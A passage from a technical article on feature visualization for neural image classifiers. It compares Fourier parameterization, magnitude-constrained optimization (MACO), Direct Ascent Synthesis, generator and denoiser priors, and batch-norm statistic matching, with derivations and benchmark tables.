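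| Adam on coefficients scaled by 1/f | 32 : 1 | 32 : 1 |

Switching plain ascent from pixels to unscaled Fourier coefficients has no effect, because AAᵀ is then the identity matrix or a multiple of it. The switch does matter with Adam, which makes the updates to whichever parameters it adjusts more equal in size. Combined with the 1/f scaling, Adam in Fourier space gives each step about the same 1/f spectrum as a photograph, much as Mordvintsev's normalization does. If plain ascent replaces Adam, scaling by 1/√f restores the 32-to-1 ratio for equal gradients. In the code, this means changing the decay power from 1 to 0.5.

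Adam also makes the choice of colour matrix matter. Plain ascent takes the same steps for every M that satisfies MMᵀ = Σ, but Adam's first step moves all the colour coordinates by the same amount, so the resulting colour change depends on M. For the gradient that favours only red, Lucid's matrix adds 0.59 units of green and 0.57 of blue for each unit of red, while a Cholesky factor with red as its first coordinate adds 0.91 and 0.82. The mismatch between the article and the code could therefore change the colours slightly, though both versions still favour brightness.

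The initial coefficients matter little, because Adam's first step moves each of them by about 0.05, five times their typical starting size. Random transformations matter more. If jitter keeps changing the sign of a fine wave's gradient, m stays small relative to the square root of v, so Adam takes smaller steps. Over the 2,560 steps of a full run, a steady gradient could move a coefficient by up to 128, while one with a random sign at each step would typically move it by about 2.5. The Fourier scaling slows all fine waves, and jitter further slows those that depend on alignment. This may explain why Olah and colleagues got better images from combining the two than from preconditioning alone.

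### Which direction is steepest?

The direction of steepest ascent, often equated with the gradient ∇L, depends on how one measures the size of a step. For a given measure, it is the change d of size ε that maximizes ∇L · d. *Feature Visualization* compares three measures.

| Measure of a step's size | Steepest direction | Effect on high frequencies |
|---|---|---|
| L2: square root of the summed squared changes | ∇L | leaves them as they are |
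| L∞: largest change to any single value | sign(∇L) | increases them |
| L2 in the decorrelated coordinates | AAᵀ∇L | reduces them |

The last direction follows from writing d = Az. The gain is then (Aᵀ∇L) · z. For a fixed length of z, this is greatest when z points along Aᵀ∇L.

The L∞ direction tends to be noisy because it discards the sizes of the gradient's entries. Suppose eight neighbouring pixels have gradients

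0.01, −0.01, 0.01, −0.01, 2, 2, 2, 2.

The alternating part holds only 0.0025% of the energy, and the L2 direction does not change this share. Taking signs gives 1, −1, 1, −1, 1, 1, 1, 1, which raises the share to half. But in a gradient of 2, 1, 2, 1, taking signs removes the alternation completely. Real gradients have mixed signs and many near-zero entries, so taking signs is more likely to increase noise, as Olah and colleagues observed.

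This comparison matters for pixel-based runs that use Adam. When gradients are steady, Adam moves every pixel by the same amount, which is close to the L∞ direction. Such a run may therefore produce more noise than plain gradient ascent, and part of the Fourier version's advantage may come from not applying Adam directly to pixels.

### Faster ascent or different images?

Olah and colleagues found that images made in the decorrelated space looked much better and developed faster. According to Lucent's introductory tutorial, pixel-based images tend to have grainy, high-frequency patterns that Fourier-based ones lack. But the change of coordinates leaves all the maxima in place, so it's unclear why the images differ. The method might only speed up the ascent towards an image that pixel-based optimization would eventually reach, or it might lead to a different maximum.

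*Feature Visualization* reports one observation suggesting that the preconditioner only speeds up gradient descent, and another suggesting that it also acts as a regularizer. Ordinary gradient descent seemed to keep improving the image as the researchers increased the number of steps exponentially, which suggests that it was slow and had not yet converged. But when they turned off every other regularizer, the preconditioner still seemed to reduce the high-frequency patterns.

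The reduction in noise isn't conclusive, because stopping early could have the same effect. Suppose that each wave has a single best strength, and that every step covers half of the remaining distance to that strength for the 1-cycle wave, but a fraction 1,024 times smaller for the 32-cycle wave. After 100 steps, the coarse wave has almost reached its best strength, while the fine wave has covered only 5% of its distance. The image therefore looks smooth, even though the best image contains plenty of fine detail. After 10,000 steps, the fine wave has covered 99% of its distance and the image is no longer smooth.

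A different objective shows how the coordinates can also change the final result. Let a be the strength of a coarse wave and b that of a fine one, and let

L(a, b) = a² + b² − a⁴/2 − b⁴/2 − 2a²b².

For non-negative strengths, this objective has two equally high peaks, one with only the coarse wave (a = 1, b = 0) and one with only the fine wave (a = 0, b = 1). From a = 0.1 and b = 0.2, plain ascent with small steps increases the fine wave's lead and ends at the fine peak. If b moves 1,024 times more slowly, a grows almost to 1 before b has changed much. The fine wave then shrinks, and the run ends at the coarse peak, where more steps won't move it to the fine one.

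A network's objective has many maxima, so both effects could occur in the same run. One could test for early stopping by taking a finished Fourier image and continuing with small steps of plain gradient ascent on its pixels, without a regularizer. If noise soon covers the image, the run had stopped before it reached a maximum and before the noise formed. If the image hardly changes and the activation has levelled off, the method has found a different maximum.

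Comparisons between finished images are harder to interpret, as Olah and colleagues acknowledge, because settings don't carry over from one parameterization to the other. A learning rate of 0.05, for example, affects pixels differently from scaled Fourier coefficients. The starting images can also differ. In ryanholbrook's program, turning off the Fourier option replaces the nearly uniform grey start with random pixel values between 0 and 1. Before the colour matrix is applied, these values vary about 14 times as much as those in the Fourier start. Some of the grain in a pixel-based result could therefore be left over from the starting image.

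*Differentiable Image Parameterizations* (2018), a follow-up article on the same site, gives two separate reasons why parameterization matters, which are that it can make optimization easier and that it can change which maximum the run reaches. The article doesn't measure how much each contributes to an ordinary feature visualization. In later results from Fel and colleagues, the Fourier method's FID on FlexiViT was worse without random transformations, which suggests that any preference for smoother maxima has limits.

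### Style transfer with other networks

*Differentiable Image Parameterizations* also tested the idea on style transfer, which redraws one picture in the style of another. The procedure passes three images through a network: a content image, a style image and the image being optimized. The content objective rewards the optimized image for activating the same neurons at the same positions as the content image does. The style objective compares patterns of activation regardless of position. For each pair of channels i and j, it adds up the products of their activations over all positions p,

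Gᵢⱼ = Σₚ aᵢ(p) · aⱼ(p),

and rewards the optimized image for matching the style image's sums. Because the sums ignore where each response occurs, they capture which features appear together without fixing the layout.

Almost all style transfer used VGG networks because attempts with other architectures consistently gave poor results. One proposed explanation is that VGG is large enough to keep information that other networks discard because it doesn't help with classification. Another is that other networks shrink their feature maps more aggressively and lose spatial detail. *Differentiable Image Parameterizations* suggests a further factor, the checkerboard gradients of most modern networks, which could make the image harder to optimize.

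The researchers kept the objectives but optimized scaled Fourier coefficients instead of pixels. With this change, a network that had not otherwise produced attractive results became usable. This is evidence that missing information wasn't the main obstacle for this network, because a new parameterization can't restore anything the network discards. The result fits the optimization explanation much better. But the evidence consists of example images, and the code also transforms the image at random, which not all style-transfer programs do. Random transformations also weaken checkerboard gradients, so they may account for some of the improvement.

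Style transfer objectives reward matching the activations of real pictures, whereas feature visualization rewards ever higher activation. Noise that drives activations far beyond their normal range therefore lowers the score in style transfer. The Fourier parameterization still helped there, which suggests that it does more than delay this kind of noise.

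## Parameterizations for deeper networks and transformers

The Fourier parameterization produces good images for GoogLeNet and VGG but much poorer ones for newer classifiers. Fel and colleagues found its images hard to interpret for ResNet50V2 and the vision transformer ViT. Their method, MACO, fixes the amplitude of each frequency in the image so the optimization can't add high-frequency energy. A later method, Direct Ascent Synthesis, builds the image from layers of different resolutions and lets the coarse ones grow faster.

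### The spectrum of transformer visualizations

To see what had gone wrong, Fel and colleagues used the Fourier method to make ten images for each of ViT's 1,000 classes and averaged the magnitudes of the images' Fourier transforms. The visualizations had much more energy at high frequencies than ImageNet photographs do. Visualizations from VGG and LeNet, a small early network, did not have this excess.

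The researchers suspect that the 1/f scaling stops working in very deep networks. The scaling slows the growth of fine waves but doesn't limit it. In the full run considered earlier, a steady gradient moves a coefficient about 50 times as far as a gradient whose sign is random. If a 32-cycle wave has the steady gradient and a 1-cycle wave has the random one, the fine wave ends with an amplitude of 2 and the coarse wave with 1.25, even after scaling.

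ViT also differs from VGG in its layers and training, so the measurement doesn't establish depth as the cause. Fel and colleagues add that the Fourier method fails on modern architectures no matter how many transformations one applies. But Plug-In Inversion, which optimizes an image using strong transformations and no Fourier coefficients, worked well on a vision transformer.

### Fixing the magnitudes

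MACO stands for Magnitude Constrained Optimization. It writes each Fourier coefficient as a magnitude r and a phase φ,

F(u, v) = r(u, v) · exp(iφ(u, v)),

and optimizes only the phases. The method works as follows.

1. Compute the Fourier magnitudes of many photographs, such as those in ImageNet, and average them at each frequency to get r.
2. Combine r with the current phases and apply the inverse Fourier transform to get an image.
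3. Add random noise to the image, crop it at random and enlarge the crop to the network's input size.
4. Run the result through the network and backpropagate the objective to the phases.
5. Update the phases and return to step 2.

The first step requires photographs, but it only has to be done once, and the same averages work for any network. Fixing the magnitudes halves the number of values to optimize and removes the need for a penalty weight or frequency scaling.

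Fel and colleagues drew the noise for each pixel uniformly from −0.1 to 0.1 and took crops that averaged 25% of the image. They ran 256 steps of NAdam, a variant of Adam, with a learning rate of 1.0. This rate would be very high for pixel values, but here it applies to phase angles. When the gradient is steady, each step changes a phase by about 1 radian, roughly a sixth of a cycle. In their 512 × 512 pixel images, this moves a wave with 1 cycle across the image by about 81 pixels and a wave with 32 cycles by about 2.5.

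A linear response L(x) = w · x shows what the optimization can still gain. If the Fourier transform of w has magnitude |W| and phase θ at each frequency, then for an image of M by N pixels

L = (1/MN) Σ r · |W| · cos(φ − θ),

where the sum runs over all frequencies. Each wave contributes most when its phase equals θ. After that, more steps gain nothing, whereas the ordinary Fourier method could keep raising the activation by making the waves stronger.

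But the constraint alone doesn't prevent adversarial patterns. Photographs have about the same energy in every octave, and a 512-pixel image spans eight octaves, from 1 to 256 cycles. If the image's brightness has a standard deviation of 0.2, the finest octave has a standard deviation of about 0.2/√8 = 0.07, or 18 of the 255 steps between black and white. In the earlier linear example, changing each value by a single step raised a logit by 5.9. An image with a natural spectrum can therefore contain fine patterns that are easily strong enough to excite the network but mean nothing to a person. MACO relies on random crops and noise to reduce how much these patterns raise the objective.

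### The benchmark

Fel and colleagues compared MACO with the Fourier method and with optimization in pixel space. The two older methods used the ten transformations in the Lucid library. Besides FID, the benchmark includes plausibility and transferability scores. The plausibility score measures how far a visualization lies from real images of its class, using activations in the network's intermediate layers, and lower values are better. Transferability is the accuracy of six other classifiers on the visualizations. The last two rows of the table show the published accuracies averaged over these classifiers.

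| Score | Method | FlexiViT | ViT | ResNetV2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plausibility (lower is better) | MACO | 1,473 | 1,097 | 1,248 |
| | Fourier | 1,815 | 1,817 | 1,837 |
| | Pixels | 1,866 | 1,920 | 1,933 |
| FID (lower is better) | MACO | 230.7 | 241.7 | 312.7 |
| | Fourier | 250.3 | 257.8 | 318.2 |
| | Pixels | 247.1 | 268.6 | 346.4 |
| Transferability (higher is better) | MACO | 81% | 64% | 91% |
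| | Fourier | 40% | 40% | 38% |

MACO scores best on every metric, but the margins vary widely. For ResNetV2, its FID is less than 2% better than the Fourier method's, but the other classifiers recognize its images more than twice as often. For FlexiViT, the Fourier method has a slightly worse FID than plain pixels.

The FID and plausibility scores may favour MACO because they measure similarity to photographs, and MACO takes its magnitudes from photographs. Transferability to other classifiers is more convincing because a natural spectrum doesn't indicate an image's intended class, but those classifiers may share some of the visualized network's sensitivity to patterns that people can't see. In an experiment by the same researchers, MACO images also helped people predict a network's responses better than Fourier images did.

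### What the constraint contributes

The earlier figures on MACO's crops and noise came from an ablation, which removes parts of a method to see what each contributes. The fuller results, all on FlexiViT, are less clear than the benchmark's. Each MACO row below also lacks everything removed in the rows above it.

| Version | Plausibility | FID |
|---|---|---|
| Full MACO | 571.7 | 211.0 |
| No transparency mask | 617.9 | 208.1 |
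| No random crops | 680.1 | 299.2 |
| No added noise | 707.3 | 324.5 |
| Fourier method with its transformations | 673.3 | 259.0 |
| Fourier method without transformations | 735.9 | 312.5 |

These numbers aren't comparable with the main benchmark, where the plausibility scores are more than twice as large.

Without any transformations, MACO has a worse FID than the Fourier method and only a slightly better plausibility score, so fixing the magnitudes seems to achieve little on its own. Most of the improvement appears when MACO also uses the crops. But the Fourier method used smaller transformations, and the ablation doesn't include a version with free magnitudes and MACO's crops and noise, so we can't tell how much of the improvement comes from the constraint and how much from better transformations.

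The transparency mask hides parts of the image that had little effect on the target. Backpropagation already computes a gradient for every pixel before it reaches the phases. MACO averages these gradients over the run and makes pixels with small averages more transparent. The mask is particularly useful with fixed magnitudes because the total contrast can't fall, so the optimizer has to put the contrast somewhere even if the target responds to only a small part of the image. Fel and colleagues conclude that the mask doesn't significantly affect the scores, but removing it worsened plausibility by 46, compared with 62 for removing the crops.

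### Features that need an unnatural spectrum

Fel and colleagues caution that a realistic image doesn't necessarily explain the network. They note that showing some features, including spurious ones, may require an image whose spectrum differs from that of natural images. MACO can't produce such an image, even if the target would respond to it strongly.

This constraint prevents MACO from covering an image with a regular texture such as stripes. An image of 32 evenly spaced sinusoidal stripes has all its variance in a single wave, but in a 512 × 512 grey image whose power falls as 1/f², that wave can hold only about one part in 20,000 of the variance. MACO can still draw stripes in a small area by lining up many waves of similar frequency. For a target that detects woven cloth or wire mesh, the visualization may therefore show a small patch of texture surrounded by unrelated shapes.

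*Back to the Baseline* (Picard, Boissin and colleagues, 2024), which shares several authors with the MACO paper, also fixed the magnitudes while searching for images that bring all the activations in a network's penultimate layer to zero. The images varied greatly between networks despite having the same magnitudes, though different starting phases could explain some of this variation.

The optimization target also affects whether the image captures the features the network relies on. In *Zero-Shot Textual Explanations via Translating Decision-Critical Features*, Yamauchi, Kera and Kawamoto (2025) used MACO in a system that explains a classifier's decisions in words. For each of 1,000 ImageNet photographs, they found the six neurons that contributed most to the predicted class and generated an image to maximize the sum of their activations. They checked whether the classifier gave the new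 image the same class as the photograph.

| Classifier | Six neurons | Six sparse-autoencoder features |
|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 92% | 83% |
| ViT | 11% | 99% |
| DINO ViT-S/8, trained without labels | 8% | 89% |

Both columns used the same image-making method, so MACO alone can't explain the poor results for raw transformer neurons. Those results fit the suggestion that each of these neurons represents several unrelated concepts. The 99% is less impressive than it looks, because the classifier was judging images that had been optimized to excite it. The images also preserved the predicted class much better than the full pattern of scores. For ViT, the cosine similarity between the photograph's logits and the new image's was only 0.44, where 1 would mean they were proportional.

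### From octaves to Direct Ascent Synthesis

Optimizing at low resolution first also favours broad shapes. DeepDream did this earlier, using a series of image sizes called octaves. By default, the notebook shrinks the starting image three times by a factor of 1.4, so an image 224 pixels wide produces versions about 82, 114, 160 and 224 pixels wide. The program runs gradient ascent on the smallest version, then enlarges the changes and adds them to the next version. A pattern that fills a given number of pixels covers more of the picture at smaller sizes, so the early steps create large shapes and the later ones add detail.

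This procedure works on one size at a time, so the later steps can't correct a badly placed shape as easily as the early ones could. Fort and Whitaker (2025), in *Direct Ascent Synthesis*, instead optimize all the resolutions together. They write the image as

x = ½ + ½ · tanh(Σᵣ resize(Pᵣ)),

where Pᵣ is a colour image of r by r pixels, and "resize" enlarges it to the full 224 × 224. The components range from 1 × 1, which sets a single colour for the whole picture, to 224 × 224. The tanh function keeps every value between 0 and 1. It has the same effect as the sigmoid in Lucid's code if one doubles the sigmoid's input.

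If r takes every whole number from 1 to 224, the components contain about 11.3 million adjustable numbers, 75 times as many as the image has colour values, so many combinations of components give the same picture. The finest component alone could produce any image within the tanh's range, so the others only change how quickly different patterns grow, not which images are possible.

### Why coarse components grow faster

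Suppose that enlarging a component copies each of its cells into a block of s × s pixels, where s = 224/r. Changing the cell changes every pixel in the block equally, so the chain rule adds up their gradients. If ḡ is the average pixel gradient in the block, the gradient for the cell is s²ḡ. A step of plain gradient ascent then changes every pixel in the block by

Δx = η · s² · ḡ,

leaving out the tanh for simplicity. The 1 × 1 component adds up the gradients of all 50,176 pixels. If they agree, that component alone changes the picture 50,176 times as fast as ordinary ascent on the pixels would. If they alternate between positive and negative, they cancel, and the coarse component doesn't change.

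The same reasoning gives the effect on the spectrum. A component needs at least two cells per cycle to represent a wave, so a wave with f cycles across the picture grows mainly through components with r ≥ 2f. Its growth is roughly proportional to

Σᵣ (224/r)² ≈ 224² · (1/(2f) − 1/224),

where r runs from 2f to 224. The sum is about 2,350 for 10 cycles, 1,050 for 20 and 410 for 40. Growth therefore falls roughly as 1/f at low frequencies and faster near the finest detail. If the pixel gradient is equally strong at every frequency, the image's magnitudes also fall roughly as 1/f and its power as 1/f², as in photographs.

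This result depends on the choice of resolutions. If each component were twice the width of the one before, fewer components would share the finer waves. Growth would then fall roughly as 1/f², and power as 1/f⁴. In practice, enlarging a component also blends neighbouring cells, which adds some smoothing.

The optimizer also affects the method's bias toward coarse shapes. Fort and Whitaker used stochastic gradient descent, which preserves differences in gradient size. Under the same simplifications, it makes a 1-cycle wave grow about 114 times as fast as a 50-cycle one. Adam moves every parameter by about the same amount, so with steady gradients, growth would depend only on the number of useful components, which is 223 for the coarse wave and 125 for the fine one. The ratio would then fall to about 1.8, so switching to Adam could remove much of the bias.

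### Evidence for Direct Ascent Synthesis

Fort and Whitaker tested the method on CLIP, a model trained to match images with captions. One part of CLIP turns an image into a list of numbers called an embedding, and another does the same for text. The objective is the cosine similarity between the image's embedding and that of a text such as "a photo of a volcanic eruption in Iceland".

Earlier work tried to get recognizable images from the same objective mainly through transformations. *What do we learn from inverting CLIP models?* (2024) started from random noise, applied random geometric changes, colour changes and noise at each step, and used explicit regularizers. Direct Ascent Synthesis uses only shifts and noise. Fort and Whitaker ran 100 steps with a learning rate of 0.2. At each step they used 32 transformed copies of the image, shifted by up to 56 pixels in each direction, with noise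 of standard deviation 0.2 added to each pixel. To avoid padding, they generated a 336 × 336 pixel image and kept the central 224 × 224 pixels. They averaged the gradients from three CLIP models, so each image took 9,600 passes.

The paper's ablation compares three images. Optimizing the pixels directly produced an adversarial pattern. Adding the transformations and the other two CLIP models produced some structure but no coherent scene. Adding the multi-resolution components as well produced a natural-looking image. The paper states that neither the transformations nor the components are enough alone, but the comparison includes no image made with only the components. Using three models improved the images only slightly, and some CLIP models worked badly for no obvious reason.

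Fort and Whitaker also plotted the power spectrum of a generated image and found a slope of about −2, as in photographs. The simplified derivation predicts the same slope, but they offer no complete theory of why the method avoids adversarial patterns. A natural spectrum is weak evidence that an image is meaningful, since noise with the right Fourier magnitudes has the same spectrum.

The rest of the evidence is mostly example images. Fort and Whitaker report no FID or recognition rates, and they compare their method with direct pixel optimization but not with the Fourier parameterization or MACO. In style transfer, they found that their method gave fewer high-frequency artifacts than pixel optimization and needed fewer steps, but they describe the comparison as somewhat subjective.

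Many of the pictures also use extra text prompts. Some encourage attractive lighting and rendering, while others discourage overlapping images or written words. Without a prompt against written words, the optimization can raise CLIP's score by spelling out the requested object instead of drawing it. These prompts help make a good picture, but for feature visualization they change the objective. For example, written words may be part of what CLIP responds to.

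### Testing the method inside a model

*Representations of Text and Images Align From Layer One* (Wybitul, Rando et al., 2026) applied Direct Ascent Synthesis to the inner layers of Gemma 3 4B, a language model that also accepts images. Fort was a co-author, so this isn't a fully independent test. The researchers recorded the activations for a word such as "Jupiter", subtracted the average activations for 100 other words, and looked for an image whose activations pointed in the same direction.

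The images were 448 × 448 pixels, with 23 components ranging from 448 × 448 down to 8 × 8 in steps of 20 pixels. Each run took 600 steps with eight transformed copies, using gradient descent with momentum. The objective also gave more weight to patches that were near the centre or already resembled the concept. With a simple average over patches, the images were more diffuse and harder to recognize, so the parameterization wasn't solely responsible for their layout.

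To judge the results, the researchers asked GPT-5 to identify the images. When told that the image showed an animal, GPT-5 recognized more than half of the animals made from the first layer. Without the hint, it recognized about 45%, and animals were the only category with reliable results. The method failed almost completely for famous people and nationalities, even with hints. Many images that GPT-5 could identify would not be easy for people to recognize, so the method is less useful for interpretability than the recognition rates suggest.

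At layers 15 and 20, recognition fell to almost zero for nearly all categories. A separate test suggests why. In roughly layers 15 to 22, the activations for "apple" and "orange" were more similar to those for white noise than to those for photographs of either fruit. If the objective scores noise above photographs, a parameterization that favours natural images works against it. InternVL 3 8B, another model of the same kind, showed neither this reversal nor the drop in recognition. The problem in Gemma therefore seems to come from how its middle layers combine image patches, and from an objective that doesn't suit those layers.

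### Hard constraint or soft preference

MACO and Direct Ascent Synthesis both favour natural spectra, but only MACO enforces one, by keeping the energy at each frequency fixed throughout the run. Direct Ascent Synthesis only slows the development of fine detail, so noise could build up with a longer run or a higher learning rate. Because its spectrum can change, it can also show a regular texture that MACO would suppress, provided that texture keeps improving the objective.

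MACO needs the average magnitudes of photographs, while Direct Ascent Synthesis needs no images. But Wybitul and colleagues warn that its preference for certain forms may still be too restrictive and hide a real match between words and images. A failed run is therefore weak evidence that the model hasn't learned the concept.

More recent work combines soft preferences with information from real images. *Implicit Inversion Turns CLIP into a Decoder* (D'Orazio, Briglia et al., 2026) represents the picture with a small neural network whose layers handle different frequencies, so coarse structure develops before detail. The method also starts from an adversarially robust initialization and adds a term that keeps the output close to natural image statistics.

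For a deep classifier, MACO is the better-tested starting point because its benchmark covers three networks and compares it numerically with older methods. To check whether fixing the magnitudes hides something, one can let them change in a finished MACO image and continue optimizing in small steps with the same crops and noise. If a few frequencies grow and a regular texture appears, the target probably responds to that texture. If energy grows across all the high frequencies and the image turns to static, the constraint was mainly suppressing noise.

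## Using learned priors and statistics of real images

MACO uses one property of photographs, the average strength of each frequency. A model can learn many other regularities from example photographs, such as which colours occur together and where an animal's legs join its body. A researcher can restrict the search to images that a trained generator can produce, follow the gradient of a model that estimates how probable an image is, or match statistics of real images directly. According to *Feature Visualization*, learned priors produce the most photorealistic pictures, but it may be unclear what came from the network under study and what from the prior.

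### Optimizing a generator's code

Nguyen, Dosovitskiy and colleagues (2016), in *Synthesizing the preferred inputs for neurons in neural networks*, replaced the pixels with the input of a generator network G. It takes a code z of 4,096 numbers and draws a 227 × 227 pixel image. The optimization looks for the code that maximizes

L(G(z)) − λ‖z‖,

with λ = 0.005. Backpropagation runs from the target to the image and on through G to the code. Both networks stay frozen, and only the code changes.

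Dosovitskiy and Brox had trained the generator G to reverse part of CaffeNet. CaffeNet represents a photograph as 4,096 activations at its first fully connected layer, fc6, and G learned to reconstruct the photograph from them. They trained G to match the original pixels, to produce images that cause similar activations in CaffeNet, and to make those images hard for a discriminator to distinguish from real ones. G has three fully connected layers followed by nine layers that enlarge the image step by step.

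For a small step, the image moves by approximately

Δx = η · JJᵀ∇L,

where J contains the derivative of every colour value with respect to every code value. This is the earlier formula for x = Az, except that J changes along with the picture. An image of this size has 154,587 colour values, so at any moment the code can move it in less than 3% of the independent directions available to a pixel-based method. Static that lies outside these directions can't build up, however strongly it would excite the target.

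The optimization can still reach codes that no photograph produces. Nguyen and colleagues therefore measured the standard deviation of each fc6 activation over validation photographs and clipped each code value to between zero and three standard deviations, which improved the images substantially. They chose λ, the learning rate and the number of steps by random search, and kept the settings that gave the best-looking images because they found no correlation between a neuron's activation and how recognizable its image was.

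The results also depend on which layer the generator inverts. Generators for convolutional layers produced many repeated fragments, while those for fully connected layers produced coherent objects. One explanation is that a single value in the fully connected layer fc6 can affect the whole image, whereas each value in a convolutional code describes only a small region, so the optimization has to coordinate the regions itself.

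Training a generator for every network would take a lot of computation, so the researchers tested whether the same one worked for other networks. It did well on an AlexNet trained to recognize 205 kinds of places, including scenes that ImageNet has no classes for. Its images were less sharp for a network that classifies 101 human actions in videos. For GoogLeNet and a 50-layer ResNet, both trained on ImageNet, quality fell as the architecture became less like CaffeNet's. This may be because the generator suits CaffeNet's features in particular, or because the gradient deteriorates through deeper networks, but the experiments don't distinguish between these explanations.

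The method also worked on hidden neurons. One neuron in the scene network had seemed to detect television screens, but the pictures generated for it showed that it also responded to people on television. The generator drew human and animal faces poorly, even for neurons that detect them. Its pictures also varied little. For "cardoon", a thistle-like plant, different starting codes produced similar close-ups of a flower against a green background, much like the nine real images that most activated the neuron.

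### Adding the gradient of a learned density

To get more variety, Nguyen, Clune and colleagues (2016), in *Plug & Play Generative Networks*, treated visualization as drawing samples from a probability distribution. Let p(x) be the probability of an image among real images and p(y | x) the probability that the network assigns to class y. By Bayes' rule, images of that class have the distribution

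p(x | y) ∝ p(x) · p(y | x).

Taking logarithms turns the product into a sum, so each factor contributes its own gradient. The update is

xₜ₊₁ = xₜ + ε₁ · ∇log p(xₜ) + ε₂ · ∇log p(y | xₜ) + noise,

where the noise is Gaussian with standard deviation ε₃. The ε₁ term moves the image towards something that looks more like a real image of any kind. The ε₂ term moves it towards the chosen class, and the noise keeps the run from settling on one picture.

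The difficulty is that nobody has a formula for p(x). However, a network that removes noise from images provides its gradient indirectly. If R(x) is the denoised version of x, and the network learned from images with Gaussian noise of variance σ², then

∇log p(x) ≈ (R(x) − x)/σ².

A single pixel shows why. Suppose its values are normally distributed with mean 0 and variance s², so the exact gradient of log p is −x/s². After adding noise of variance σ², the best estimate of the original value is R(x) = x · s²/(s² + σ²), which gives

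(R(x) − x)/σ² = −x/(s² + σ²).

With s = 1 and σ = 0.1, this is within 1% of the exact gradient. The prior here shrinks the pixel towards zero, as an L2 penalty does. The L2 penalty is therefore a very crude prior, under which pixels are independent and normally distributed. A denoiser trained on real data can learn how values depend on one another.

Nguyen and colleagues express older methods as settings of the same three multipliers.

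| Method | ε₁ (prior) | ε₂ (target) | ε₃ (noise) |
|---|---|---|---|
| No regularization | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| L2 penalty on the pixels or the generator's code | λ | 1 | 0 |
| Separate denoiser for the code | 10⁻⁵ | 1 | 10⁻⁵ |
| Best version | 10⁻⁵ | 1 | 10⁻¹⁷ |

For the denoisers, ε₁ also absorbs the division by σ², so its size isn't directly comparable with λ.

Their pixel denoiser modelled images badly, and the run moved slowly from one picture to another. They therefore returned to the generator's code and trained a seven-layer denoiser on it, but the pictures were not much better than with the generator alone. The best version uses the generator as part of the denoiser. It generates the picture G(z), passes it back through CaffeNet to fc6, and uses the resulting activations as R(z). A code that no real image would produce tends to change on this round trip, so the prior term pulls it towards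 codes that stay nearly the same.

Exact sampling of this type pairs a gradient step of ε²/2 with noise of standard deviation ε. The best version uses almost no noise, far less than this rule requires, so it is closer to gradient ascent with a learned prior than to exact sampling. It still produced much more varied pictures than the generator method, which suggests that most of the improvement comes from the prior term rather than the noise. Raising ε₁ made the pictures less specific to the class.

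The researchers also visualized a hidden AlexNet neuron that others had identified as a face detector. The images included several kinds of human faces, dog faces, the windows of a house, and something like green hair above a flesh-coloured patch. A single optimized image would have missed most of these. But the prior didn't exclude every meaningless image. When the researchers replaced the classifier with a captioning network, some images scored highly for a caption but were unrecognizable to people.

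### Diffusion models as priors

Diffusion models are a more recent source of priors. They learn to remove different amounts of noise from images, and generate an image by starting with pure noise and denoising it in many steps. Since a denoiser gives the gradient of log p, one can add the target's gradient at each step.

*DAM* (2024) does this for classifiers of 3D point clouds, which represent an object as a set of points in space. Early samples are almost pure noise, unlike the classifier's training data, so the classifier's gradients are unreliable. A twin classifier trained on noisy data guides these early steps, and the original classifier takes over as the outline becomes regular. This adds another source of ambiguity, because the overall shape may reflect the twin rather than the classifier being studied.

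Other methods leave the diffusion process unchanged and optimize its text prompt. In *DEXTER* (2025), CLIP's text encoder turns the prompt into an embedding, Stable Diffusion generates an image from it, and the classifier receives the image. Every stage is differentiable, so the gradient of a class or hidden neuron can reach the prompt while the diffusion model stays frozen. *Diffexplainer* (2024) argues that older generators limit which of a classifier's biases can appear, because they can't produce some of the patterns that excite an output. It interprets the prominent legs in its image for CaffeNet's "ostrich" class as a sign of what the classifier focuses on. This is a useful hypothesis to test, but the diffusion model could also tend to draw ostriches with prominent legs.

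*A Distributional View for Visual Mechanistic Interpretability* argues that converting an image to a prompt inevitably loses information. The loss is mild for class outputs, since a prompt can usually name the class, but it can make the method ineffective for units inside the network. For example, a phrase can hardly specify a curve with a certain radius and angle, though it can describe ostrich legs fairly well.

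The paper's alternative, EnergyDPS, avoids the prompt and follows what the title calls a "KL-minimal soft-constraint principle". KL divergence measures how far one probability distribution is from another. A standard result says that, among all distributions with a given average activation, the one closest to p(x) in this sense is

q(x) ∝ p(x) · exp(βL(x)),

where β depends on the required activation. The gradient of log q is ∇log p + β∇L, so it contains the same prior and target terms as Plug and Play. It also works for any unit, because L doesn't have to be a class probability. The paper describes the resulting visualizations as lossless. Removing the prompt avoids one loss of information, but p(x) still influences everything in the picture that the target doesn't determine.

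### Matching patches and stored statistics

Image statistics can be matched without a generator or a density model. Wei, Zhou and colleagues (2015), in *Understanding Intra-Class Knowledge Inside CNN*, introduced a patch prior for correcting unnatural colours. They had started feature inversion from photographs with shuffled colour channels. This produced several differently coloured images whose activations in the last pooling layer differed from the original's by less than 1%, so the activations barely constrained the overall colour.

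Their penalty compares every small patch of the image with the most similar patch in a database of photographs:

R(x) = Σₚ ‖xₚ − dₚ‖²,

where xₚ is a patch of the image and dₚ its nearest match. Before comparing patches, the method adjusts them for the mean and standard deviation of the whole image. It then alternates between finding the best matches and changing the image with those matches fixed. For class visualization, the database contains patches from validation images of the same class.

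For feature inversion, Wei and colleagues instead retrieved patches with similar activations from a database of a million. Over 100 images, the average relative distance from the original photograph fell from 0.51 with a random start to 0.32 with the patch prior. Using the same patches only to choose the starting image gave 0.45. The smaller distance doesn't mean the network stored the correct colours. If recoloured images have nearly the same activations, the database must supply much of the colour.

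Yin, Molchanov and colleagues (2019), in *Dreaming to Distill*, avoid an external database with DeepInversion, which uses statistics stored in the network. Many convolutional networks contain batch-normalization layers, which rescale each channel during training and keep a running record of its mean μ̂ and variance σ̂². DeepInversion penalizes images whose activations have different statistics:

R(x) = Σₗ ‖μₗ(x) − μ̂ₗ‖ + Σₗ ‖σ²ₗ(x) − σ̂²ₗ‖,

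where l runs over the layers. The full objective also includes a classification loss, total variation and an L2 penalty.

The method works best on a batch of images. Suppose a channel responds with an average of 10 to the one photograph in ten that contains stripes and 0 to the rest, so its stored mean is 1. A batch of ten images can match this mean with one striped image, but a single image has to contain faint stripes even if stripes have nothing to do with its class. In later tests on ResNet50, reducing the batch from 64 images to one lowered the proportion of images that CLIP recognized from 29.9% to 4.7%.

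Other classifiers recognized DeepInversion's images much more often than images made with only total variation and an L2 penalty, a method Yin and colleagues call DeepDream. On images made from ResNet-50, VGG-11's accuracy rose from 6.7% to 80.1% and Inception-V3's from 27.6% to 92.7%.

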